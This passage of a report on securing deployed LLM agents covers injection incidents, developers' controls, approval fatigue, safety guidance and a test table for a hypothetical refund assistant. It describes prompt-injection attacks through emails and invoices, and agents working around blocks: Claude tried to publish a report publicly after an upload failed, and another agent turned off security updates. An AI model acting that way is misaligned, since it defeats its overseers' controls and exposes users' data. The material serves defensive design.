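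Some developers may never have made a decision about authentication. Padilla points out that MCP was designed mainly for local servers, which the operating system protects from outsiders, and that the standard way to set up a remote server leaves it open by default. Kraishan found that most of the exposure came from a few settings that common templates encourage. Even a line that explicitly turns authentication off may have come from a template. If so, the scans may reveal more about the people who wrote the templates than about the thousands of developers who used them.

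Incident accounts are better evidence of what people believed than scans are, but some came from companies with interests to protect. Amazon was responding to a newspaper, and Anthropic was describing failures of its own product. Ravia was inferring Microsoft's reasoning from the outside. Eykholt and colleagues could at least ask the IBM developers what they had relied on.

A company's fixes after an incident are sometimes better evidence of what it had relied on to prevent one than its explanations are. Amazon made peer review mandatory, which suggests that it had relied on engineers having the right permissions. Anthropic disconnected its evaluations from the live web, which suggests that it had relied on models to leave real sites alone. These are inferences, since a company may add a protection only because customers expect it to do something.

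### Failures that appear in both kinds of evidence

The sources overlap most clearly on unchecked output. EchoLeak began with an injected email, but the data could leave only because the employee's browser acted on the model's output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the same weakness in databases, browsers and other components, and Padilla confirmed cases in live servers where a tool passed on its input without checking it. Improper output handling came last in OWASP's 2026 ranking, which was based on both practitioners' views and incident data, and this may lead some teams to give it too little attention.

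Excessive access is another recurring problem. Kiro had enough access to delete a live system, and hundreds of tools on the internet offer command execution to anyone. Kraishan's corrected rate for overly broad permissions was only 0.21%, but this was among the least accurate parts of the scan, where ten of 42 findings were real. Source code rarely shows how much access a task needs, so scanning it is a poor way to find this problem.

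A less obvious failure occurs when someone makes a sensible decision to approve an address or a name but doesn't control what it leads to. Copilot's page trusted a Microsoft address that could pass data to an outsider. A shortened link could get around the limits on Claude's fetching tool. An MCP server can keep its registered name while its traffic goes to a new host.

Other failures appear in only one kind of evidence. A missing login is the most common serious problem in Kraishan's scan, but none of these incidents began with one. Persistence appears only in the incident reports. It depends on what a model does when it meets an obstacle, so a scan of code or settings would miss it even if it were common.

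## How developers limit what their agents can do

A developer can prevent a lot of harm without thinking about attackers. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant could look up orders and draft replies but not issue refunds, because its developer didn't yet trust it with money. It then couldn't refund £400 in response to a hostile email. If an interviewer asked this developer about security, the developer might give a short and worrying answer, even though the product would be fairly safe.

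Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how teams build agents rather than what risks they worry about. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in final pilots, and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

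### Short runs and fixed workflows

Of the 60 respondents who gave a number of steps, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten before a person intervened, including 47% who said fewer than five. Limits were looser in the full survey, which also covered prototypes and research systems, so teams may tighten them before release.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of their agents' steps. In one insurance application, the agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with strict automated tests.

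A fixed workflow for the lamp shop might have the code look up the order, use the model to check whether the email describes damage, and take the refund amount from the order record. A hostile email could still make the model wrongly answer "yes", but it couldn't change the amount or trigger another tool. The workflow would be less flexible, so a customer who wanted a refund for the lamp and a replacement for the bulbs would probably have to wait for staff.

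### Security as a by-product

The teams that spoke to Pan and colleagues had limited their agents mostly to make them reliable. They said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they saw as "implicitly achieved" through the design. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes a remedy for an engineer to carry out. Three teams used sandboxes, and one put a layer of its own code between the agent and the company's tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but reported that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

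The survey is only limited evidence that security came second. Only 29 people answered, of whom eleven (38%) ranked technical performance as their top challenge, five (17%) compliance and user trust, and one (3%) transparency and governance. None of these categories included defence against attacks, which was grouped with testing and connecting to old software under "system integration and validation". Respondents may also have ranked a challenge low because their team had already dealt with it.

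The interviews are better evidence that teams rely on design for security than that the designs work, because nobody attacked these 20 agents. Eykholt and colleagues broke into products whose IBM developers had also thought that their containers and command lists were enough. Pan and colleagues found many participants through professional networks and chose agents that had reached users, so careless teams may be missing from the sample.

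### What read-only access leaves open

The refund assistant shows how much protection read-only access can give. If the developer removes the refund tool, the assistant can still read orders and reply to customers, but staff issue the refunds.

| Threat | With read-only access |
|---|---|
| An email obtains a £400 refund | The assistant can't issue one, though it could recommend one to staff |
| The refund goes to the wrong order | Less likely, but staff may copy the order number that the assistant suggests |
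| A reply contains another customer's address | Still possible |
| A reply promises ninety days for returns | Still possible |
| Someone forges a customer's email address | Still possible, though the forger gets order details instead of money |
| Thousands of long emails use up the quota of model calls | Still possible |

Read-only access removes the shop's most direct way of losing money, but it does little to prevent leaks, because the assistant can still put confidential details in a reply. The developer may not think of a reply as an action because it changes nothing in the database. Tools that fetch web pages can also leak data, though they seem only to read. If an attacker gets the model to request an address ending in a customer's postcode, whoever runs that site receives the postcode.

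Many deployed agents have access to confidential data that they could leak. Of the 29 respondents who described their data, 20 (69%) said their agent retrieved confidential or sensitive information, and 19 said it took live input from users, so at least ten of the agents did both. One healthcare team protected patients' records through a contract that stopped the model's supplier from training on them, but such a contract can't stop the agent from showing one patient's details to somebody else.

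A ten-step limit wouldn't help much either. It can stop an agent that has strayed from its task, but the original refund assistant needed only two tool requests to look up an order and pay the refund.

Limiting an agent to internal users helps more, because employees have more to lose than strangers and can correct mistakes before a customer sees them. About 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served employees, but 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served outside businesses. Even an agent that only staff can use may read text from strangers, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in the EchoLeak case.

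### The controls IBM's developers used

The 35 IBM developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues used similar limits. Their controls came up mainly in the bow-tie diagrams. Each diagram covered only one risk, so the counts probably understate how common each control was.

| Control | Developers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows and output limits | 15 | An agent may answer only in a set format |
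| Validation of actions | 14 | A second agent checks that an explanation matches the recommended steps |
| Filtering of data | 11 | Dummy values replace personal details |
| Access control | 9 | An agent can retrieve only what its user may see |
| Limits on tools | 8 | Each tool has one narrow purpose |
| Human confirmation | 7 | An agent asks before it runs a delete function |
| Simpler goals | 5 | A team gives its agent easier problems |
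| Timeouts | 3 | The application stops an agent that has tried too many times |

Some of these controls address leaks, which read-only access does not. One developer's agent could use both a confidential sales database and Google Search, but the team never let it combine the two. Otherwise, the agent could have sent a customer's name to Google in a search. The rule works because it restricts the flow of data between the tools, whereas a list of approved tools would have allowed the agent to use both without that restriction.

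### What each control costs

Lee and colleagues see a basic conflict in these choices. Companies add autonomy and tools to make a product more useful, and developers then take some of them away to reduce the risk. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." By the time of the interview, the agent that had written its own database searches ran as a "predefined workflow".

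Fixed workflows and simpler goals make an agent safer but less useful. Removing excessive agency, however, shouldn't make a product worse at its task. For example, an honest user loses nothing if an agent can't read other people's files. Filtering does little harm when nobody needs the hidden details, but one developer pointed out that a bank's customers may need to see a transaction ID.

Making actions reversible can also keep the agent useful. One developer's team made sure that "whatever the agent does can be undone." The lamp shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it, giving staff time to cancel a bad one while the assistant kept handling requests. This developer and one other noted that some actions can't be undone. The shop can't unsend an email containing someone's address, so it would have to delay replies too, and customers would notice the wait.

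### Controls that can themselves go wrong

Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls used language models too. One said that adding such a check meant "introducing another point of failure". Another called a disclaimer about possible mistakes "a crappy solution".

A model that checks an agent's actions can make a product safer but more annoying to use, so the worry about a second point of failure is more justified for reliability than for safety. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of the agent's actions is harmful and the checker blocks 80% of those. Only one action in 500 then does harm. But if the checker also blocks 1% of good actions, a task of ten good actions has nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99^10).

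A check that can only block actions doesn't create new harmful ones, but it can increase risk if the team trusts it enough to remove a more reliable safeguard. If the lamp shop's developer added a model that reviewed refunds and then dropped the £100 cap, the shop could easily end up worse off.

### Approval by a person

Human confirmation came up in only seven of the IBM interviews, but it is common in finished agent products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined the public documentation of 21 systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent could open, and 14 let them write rules. The researchers found no system that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

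When an action needs approval, the agent can't take it until a person agrees. This control is weakened by *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many harmless requests stop reading them. Wang and colleagues write that users become "OK-button machines" and that a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts. Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of prompts, but each click widens what the agent may do from then on, and only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow it again. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired.

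The best measurement of this fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 people to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. But real users approved 97% of requests, which is consistent with many of them clicking without reading.

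Approval requests may also give even a careful user too little information to know when to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

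Earlier steps can also make an otherwise harmless action harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

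The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers equally among four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
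| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers clearly made better decisions when they had more information. It is less certain that organising the information around consequences helped, because the plausible range for the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points included zero. Even with the best design, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand will probably be less alert, as Anthropic's much lower refusal rate also suggests.

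A developer can use these results to decide where to require approval. If the lamp shop handled 100 refunds a day, a clerk who spent 33 seconds on each would need about 55 minutes. The code could pay refunds that match the order record and fall under a low limit, leaving perhaps five a day for the clerk. Each approval request could show the customer's complaint, the price and any earlier refunds, as well as the amount and order number.

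Even with fewer requests to review, a clerk who has stopped handling refunds may forget what a suspicious claim looks like. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people lose the skills they need for oversight when a system does the work for them. It recommends that companies rotate reviewers and keep them practised in the work.

### Whether the limits have loosened

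Since Pan and colleagues finished their study in November 2025, models have become able to work alone for much longer. Most of the evidence on how developers have responded concerns coding agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That seems right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing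 information or a correction, so the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users would stop a harmful command in time.

Agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models still looked fairly restricted. About 80% of tool requests came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model classified each request on its own, so these figures may miss checks elsewhere in a product. People appeared to be involved in 87% of requests for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where approving each step takes more work.

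Agents also seem to be getting more tools that let them act, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that act rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' finding about read-only agents. Stein cautions that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and about 90% of them were for software work. Still, a survey asking the same questions today might well find fewer read-only agents.

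In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that most individual subscribers and small teams no longer have to approve each action. A model now reviews the actions and blocks risky ones, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its apps. Wang and colleagues had reported only a few months earlier that every product kept a person in the security process. Many users had already turned off permission checks themselves, and a quarter of interactive sessions started without them.

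By Anthropic's figures, the replacement is an improvement. The model blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the paid testers had seen, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Having a person approve every action as well would therefore have raised the total to 943. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

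A blocked agent usually looks for another way to finish the task, as Claude did on real websites. In one case inside the company, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public site, and the reviewing model stopped it. Developers who replace approval with automatic blocking also need to block such alternatives.

There is too little evidence to say how far developers have loosened limits on agents outside software development, but the reasons they gave for those limits suggest how it could happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval for agents that demonstrate reliability. That is sensible for accidents, because thousands of ordinary cases are good evidence about the next one, but they are poor evidence about an attack. Suppose staff at the lamp shop approve 5,000 of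 the assistant's suggested refunds without a correction, and the developer then gives it the refund tool. If none of those emails was hostile, the approvals don't show how the assistant would respond to one that was. The developer, who had withheld the tool because the assistant might make mistakes, may not realise that withholding it was also the shop's main protection against prompt injection.

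## What safety guidance for deployers should contain

The lamp shop's developer could have learned from good guidance that withholding the refund tool also defended against prompt injection. The guidance would have helped only if the developer had seen it before adding the tool, had a reason to act on it and knew what to build instead. Lee and colleagues call these three conditions awareness, motivation and ability. Most of the guidance published by late 2026 helps with awareness, but it gives developers few reasons to act, and small teams would struggle to follow some of it.

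### What the main documents ask, and of whom

OWASP wrote its 2026 list for developers, software architects, security teams and heads of security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's post on prompt injection. It was also one of six agencies, from five countries, that wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a framework for organisations that use agents. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a May update added case studies and covered agents from outside suppliers.

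NIST, the US standards agency, was at an earlier stage, and in January it asked the public for information on securing agents (NIST, 2026). Its existing guidance was more general, such as a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and a framework for managing AI risk. Model providers also advise developers, as OpenAI does in its function calling guide.

| Source | Who has to act | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
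| OWASP | People who design and build the application | Assume that attackers will get past the model's instructions; give the model fewer tools, functions and permissions |
| David C | Developers, security teams and whoever owns the risk | Limit the system with fixed code, keep useful logs and accept that some risk remains |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Organisations that design, deploy or run agents | Never give an agent broad access; use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
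| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Limit the risks in advance, assign responsibility, set points for human approval and inform users |
| OpenAI's function calling guide | Application builders | Use strict formats and let code supply the values it already knows |

The security bodies agree on the main technical advice, which is to limit what the model can do because nobody can guarantee how it will behave. The tests of defences and the penetration tests by IBM's researchers support this advice.

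### Knowing about the risk

David C puts awareness first, and notes that many but not all courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection. A course or a list is enough for a developer who has never heard of prompt injection, but may not be enough for one who knows the term and doesn't recognise the problem in their own design.

Detailed scenarios help more with that. In one from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent sorts customers' support tickets and looks up their accounts. The organisation gives the agent broad access when it starts up, and adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over that component. Because the agent relies on its earlier permission decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should need a new check each time, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

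This could prompt the lamp shop's developer to ask whether the payment code checks each refund at the moment it pays or relies on an earlier check. If the code checks an order's eligibility only when an email arrives, two emails about the same lamp could both pass before either refund goes through.

The agencies also describe failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent meant to keep a system running that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They say much less about harm to people outside the organisation, which developers also tend to overlook. Lee and colleagues suggest that teams use generative AI to look for such harms while a product is still being designed.

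The number of documents is itself an obstacle. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI practitioners were confused about which governance frameworks applied to them. OWASP links its risks to entries in several other catalogues, including its own list for agents. An auditor will find those links useful, but the lamp shop's developer mainly needs to know what to read first.

### Having a reason to act

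Most of this advice is for readers who already want to reduce the risk. The IBM developers often wanted to, but engineering effort, deadlines and other features got in the way. Describing prompt injection again wouldn't change that, but estimating the losses it could cause might.

David C's advice to imagine an attacker with direct access to the tools is a good way to estimate possible losses. Suppose an attacker writes an email that gets a £95 refund, just under the lamp shop's cap. Fifty such emails would cost the shop £4,750, because the cap limits each refund but not the total. A £500 daily limit on automatic refunds would cut the worst day's loss to £500, though honest customers might have to wait for staff once the limit was reached. If the limit takes half a day to write, the shop's owner can weigh that work against the loss it would prevent, which a ranking that puts prompt injection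 first doesn't make possible.

Lee and colleagues propose two other ways to motivate developers: a shared collection of examples that show a product before and after a team reduced a risk, and stories about the people a failure would affect. They add that neither will work unless managers give reducing risk the same priority as commercial goals. Guidance written only for developers is therefore likely to fail in a company whose managers put the release date first.

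Regulation, including the EU AI Act, also prompted some developers in Lee and colleagues' study to act. But when NIST asked for advice, several trade associations wanted voluntary guidance, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Voluntary guidance can still be influential if large customers or auditors insist on it, but a small shop is unlikely to be audited.

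One of those associations, ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written for companies with enormous resources would shut out small ones. ACT has an interest in lighter requirements, but its warning is reasonable because a business without a security team can't follow a recommendation that requires one.

### Being able to follow the advice

Almost any developer can follow advice to remove unnecessary tools or set a quota on how many requests one source can make. Infosecurity Magazine gives the quota as an example of OWASP's measures against runaway use. OWASP arranges its measures against leaks in tiers, so that a small team can start with the basic ones.

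OWASP's advice on misinformation is harder to carry out. It recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources, which the lamp shop already does by giving the model its returns policy. It also recommends that the model verify claims before acting. A developer can ask for this in the system prompt but can't ensure that the model does it. A stronger control would be to have ordinary code copy the thirty-day limit from the policy file into every reply about returns.

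The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is easy to understand but would rule out many existing products, since many of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey handle confidential data. The advice is of little use to a developer whose company has already sold such a product, but more useful to whoever decides whether to build an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also ask organisations to consider simpler options, including dropping a task that has little value. The lamp shop, for instance, could put a refund form on its website and let fixed rules handle the clear cases.

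Eykholt and colleagues give more technical advice, based on what went wrong in their penetration tests. They recommend four kinds of control for every agent:

- A sandbox that treats any code the agent runs as untrusted. It should have few privileges, contain no leftover credentials and connect only to approved outside addresses.
- Access rules that depend on the current task as well as the agent's general role. The rules might consider who made the request, who owns the repository and how sensitive the data is.
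- Checks on whatever enters and leaves the model, including each tool request.
- Logs of the agent's reasoning, actions and results, so that staff can find out why it misbehaved.

The first two measures would have prevented the worst results of both tests. For example, restricting outgoing connections would have stopped the testers' commands from linking the container to their own server. The third is less dependable when it means searching text for signs of injection.

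The researchers name several Linux security mechanisms that many application developers have probably never configured. They acknowledge this problem, arguing that the attack surfaces of agents have outgrown typical developers' expertise.

### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies publish tables that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. Eykholt and colleagues observe that AI developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to users who can't fully judge the risks. Two of the IBM developers in Lee and colleagues' study disagreed about users' responsibility. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it didn't work well. The other said that if an agent makes a mistake, "you don't want to fire an employee because of it."

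A fair way to divide the duties is to ask who can actually carry out each one:

| Party | What it can do about the refund assistant | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to resist injection, publish test results and give notice before retiring a version | Know which refunds the shop would allow |
| Application builder | Put limits in code, restrict access, keep logs and test the whole system | Make the model follow every instruction |
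| Deploying organisation | Decide whether the assistant should handle money, how much loss is acceptable and who reviews refunds | Judge the remaining risk unless the builder explains it |
| User | Give correct details, report mistakes and, if a member of staff, refuse a bad refund | See hidden text or the permissions behind a reply |

By this standard, the owner who tagged an issue for the GitHub assistant wasn't responsible for what happened in the assistant's container, which the owner had no way to see.

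Singapore's framework takes a similar approach, at least for organisations. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains that, under the framework, they should assign responsibilities internally and agree with outside parties, such as model developers, on who carries which risks and obligations. Large companies can negotiate such terms, but the lamp shop will probably have to accept the model provider's standard contract. It should therefore assume it will pay for any bad refund.

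According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an organisation following the framework should tell users what actions an agent can take, what data it can use and what they are responsible for. It should also consider training employees to oversee agents. This guidance is useful for a clerk who approves refunds. But it would be unfair for a shop to use a customer's stated responsibilities to avoid honouring its assistant's false promise about returns, because the customer can check the assistant's reply only by asking the shop.

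In a small business, one person may both build the application and deploy it. By choosing a number in the code, the lamp shop's developer could then decide how much money the shop might lose. Good guidance would tell the developer to take that decision to the owner.

### Where a team falls under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides the roles differently. It defines a *provider* as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

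The Act treats the model and the product around it separately. The company that supplies the lamp shop's model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The shop is the provider of the refund assistant, an AI system, because it built the assistant and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer, because it uses the assistant. Under the Act, a company that builds a system around an AI model, whether its own or someone else's, is a *downstream provider*.

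If the shop instead bought an assistant that a software company sold under its own brand, the software company would be the provider and the shop only the deployer. But if the shop paid a contractor to build the assistant and ran it under the shop's name, the shop would still be the provider, because the definition includes having a system developed by someone else.

A team that sees itself as using somebody else's AI could easily look up the deployer's duties and miss the provider's. A provider must, for example, make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. If the lamp shop serves customers in the EU, it would have to build this notice into the assistant's emails and couldn't leave it to the model's supplier.

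The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so guides written before then may give the wrong dates.

### Teaching developers or asking less of them

The developers of the email and market report system told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that they would need checklists or other templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their *tickets*, the individual tasks in a team's work-tracking system. One wrote that "templates would make it so much easier" and that the link to tickets alone would make a huge difference.

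They are probably right about tickets, because a threat in a separate report may have no owner and no deadline. A ticket that assigns one developer to hold refunds above £100, and describes the test the code must pass, will come up whenever the team plans its work. The team may still put other tickets first. An IBM team, for example, depended on a tool whose owners didn't consider its vulnerability a priority. The template also has to include the right threats, and all three methods the researchers applied to this company's system left out excessive agency.

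Eykholt and colleagues want to ask less of developers by having researchers supply hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a few calls, without becoming an expert in prompt injection. The scans of MCP servers support this approach, since much of the exposure Kraishan found came from a few settings in common templates. If the templates' maintainers changed those settings, thousands of later servers could be safer even if their developers never read any guidance.

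But supplying a sandbox is not enough if developers or users have to configure it correctly. Eykholt and colleagues also analysed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps, as it stood in February 2026. It had sandboxes and several lists of permitted users and tools, but by default its main session ran outside the sandbox, usually with all the privileges of the person who installed it. In theory, an injected instruction could have made it rewrite its own security settings.

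OpenClaw's rules could apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and the order of precedence was complicated. A user could write a valid rule that allowed more than they intended. An audit might not flag the mistake, because the rule doesn't show what the user meant. A prebuilt sandbox therefore reduces a developer's effort only if it is on by default and rarely needs adjusting.

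A sandbox also wouldn't do much for the lamp shop, because the refund assistant doesn't run code and a fraudulent refund would go through the approved connection to the payment company. The equivalent for the shop would be a payment key that allows only refunds, up to a set amount. Even then, the payment company couldn't know whether a customer's lamp had arrived broken.

Isolation, restricted connections and logging are similar in most products, so whoever supplies the framework or platform should build them in. The rules for refunds vary from shop to shop, so developers have to learn how to find and enforce such rules themselves. Developers also need to know what each built-in protection guards against, or they may turn it off when it blocks something useful.

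### Whether guidance changes what developers build

Older experiments on conventional software support parts of both approaches. In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues had 54 Android developers write security-related code. Those who could use only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, wrote significantly less secure code than those who used the official documentation. But the documentation group got significantly less of its code to work. A developer with a deadline will probably choose the source that gets the product working, so the safest place for a security check is in the example code that people copy. For example, a vendor's sample refund tool could include a refund limit.

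Explicit requirements also matter. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to build part of a website that stored passwords. Several of the ten who were told to store the passwords securely did so, compared with none of the ten who weren't. The study was small and tested only students, but it supports writing safety checks into development tickets.

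The evidence on simpler tools is more mixed. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar and colleagues gave 256 Python developers encryption tasks to complete with one of five libraries. Libraries designed to be simple prevented some insecure choices, but developers still struggled when the documentation was poor or a feature they needed was missing. In about a fifth of the tasks where the code worked, the developer wrongly believed it was secure.

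Advice may work best when developers receive it as they make a mistake. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues tested this in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), a study with 53 participants and a library that warned of insecure use and suggested a correction. Of those who received the warning, 73% fixed their code. An agent framework could similarly warn developers whenever an amount chosen by the model reaches a payment function unchecked.

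These results may not carry over fully to LLM applications. Encryption has known right answers that a library can check for, but whether £100 is a sensible limit depends on the shop, so a framework can't check it. In the studies of LLM developers, Lee and colleagues asked participants what they had done, and the seven people in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' survey judged a report on methods they hadn't used. Neither study compared products built with and without guidance. Researchers could do so by having several teams build the same refund assistant, some with a checklist, some with a library that has safe defaults and some with neither, and then attacking the finished assistants.

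### A worked table for the refund assistant

Guidance for a particular product can be short. The table below lists the assumptions that developers carry over from conventional software, with a question, a control and a test for each.

The developer can run many of the tests without a language model by replacing it with a *stub*, a few lines of code that return whatever tool request the tester chooses, such as a £400 refund. If the payment code refuses the request, that refusal doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email or which model the shop uses. To test what the assistant writes to customers, the developer has to try many emails on the real model, and the results are less certain.

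| Inherited assumption | Question to ask | Control to put in code | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will obey a rule in the system prompt | What happens if it ignores the rule? | Hold any refund above £100 for staff, and stop automatic refunds at £500 a day | Have the stub request £400, then many refunds of £95 |
| Prompt injection has a complete fix | What could the sender do with direct control of the tools? | Take the order number from the matched account, limit the refund to the price paid and check just before paying that nobody has refunded the order | Have the stub request another customer's order, £60 for a £38 lamp and the same refund twice |
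| A filter will catch hostile emails | What protects the shop when the filter misses one? | Apply every refund limit whatever the filter decides | Switch off the filter and repeat the tests above |
| The shop's own database is safe to read | Who wrote each field? | Leave delivery notes and other customer-written fields out of the model's input unless the task needs them | Put a recognisable phrase in a delivery note and look for it in the input |
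| A product that passed its tests will keep working | What has changed since the last test? | Request a dated model version and block a release until the tests have run again | Run at least 300 realistic emails from start to finish; no failures would suggest a failure rate below about 1% |
| A person's approval makes an action safe | Can the clerk see what would justify a refusal? | Show the complaint, price and earlier refunds, and tie the approval to one order and amount | Add some bad refunds to the clerk's queue and count the approvals; change an amount after approval and check that the code refuses it |
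| Infrastructure that was safe before is still safe | What could an attacker reach from the assistant's server? | Use a payment key that only allows refunds, and block connections the assistant doesn't need | From that server, try to open other company files and contact an unapproved address |
| Monitoring will notice an attack | Would a fraudulent refund look unusual? | Record the email, tool request and result together, and alert staff to repeated refusals | Cause ten refusals from one account, see who gets the alert and trace one refund back to its email |
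| An assistant that only reads and replies can do no harm | What could a reply reveal or promise? | Load only the matched customer's records, send replies only to the address on the account and insert the return period from the policy file | Ask for another customer's address and for a ninety-day return in many different ways, and read the replies |
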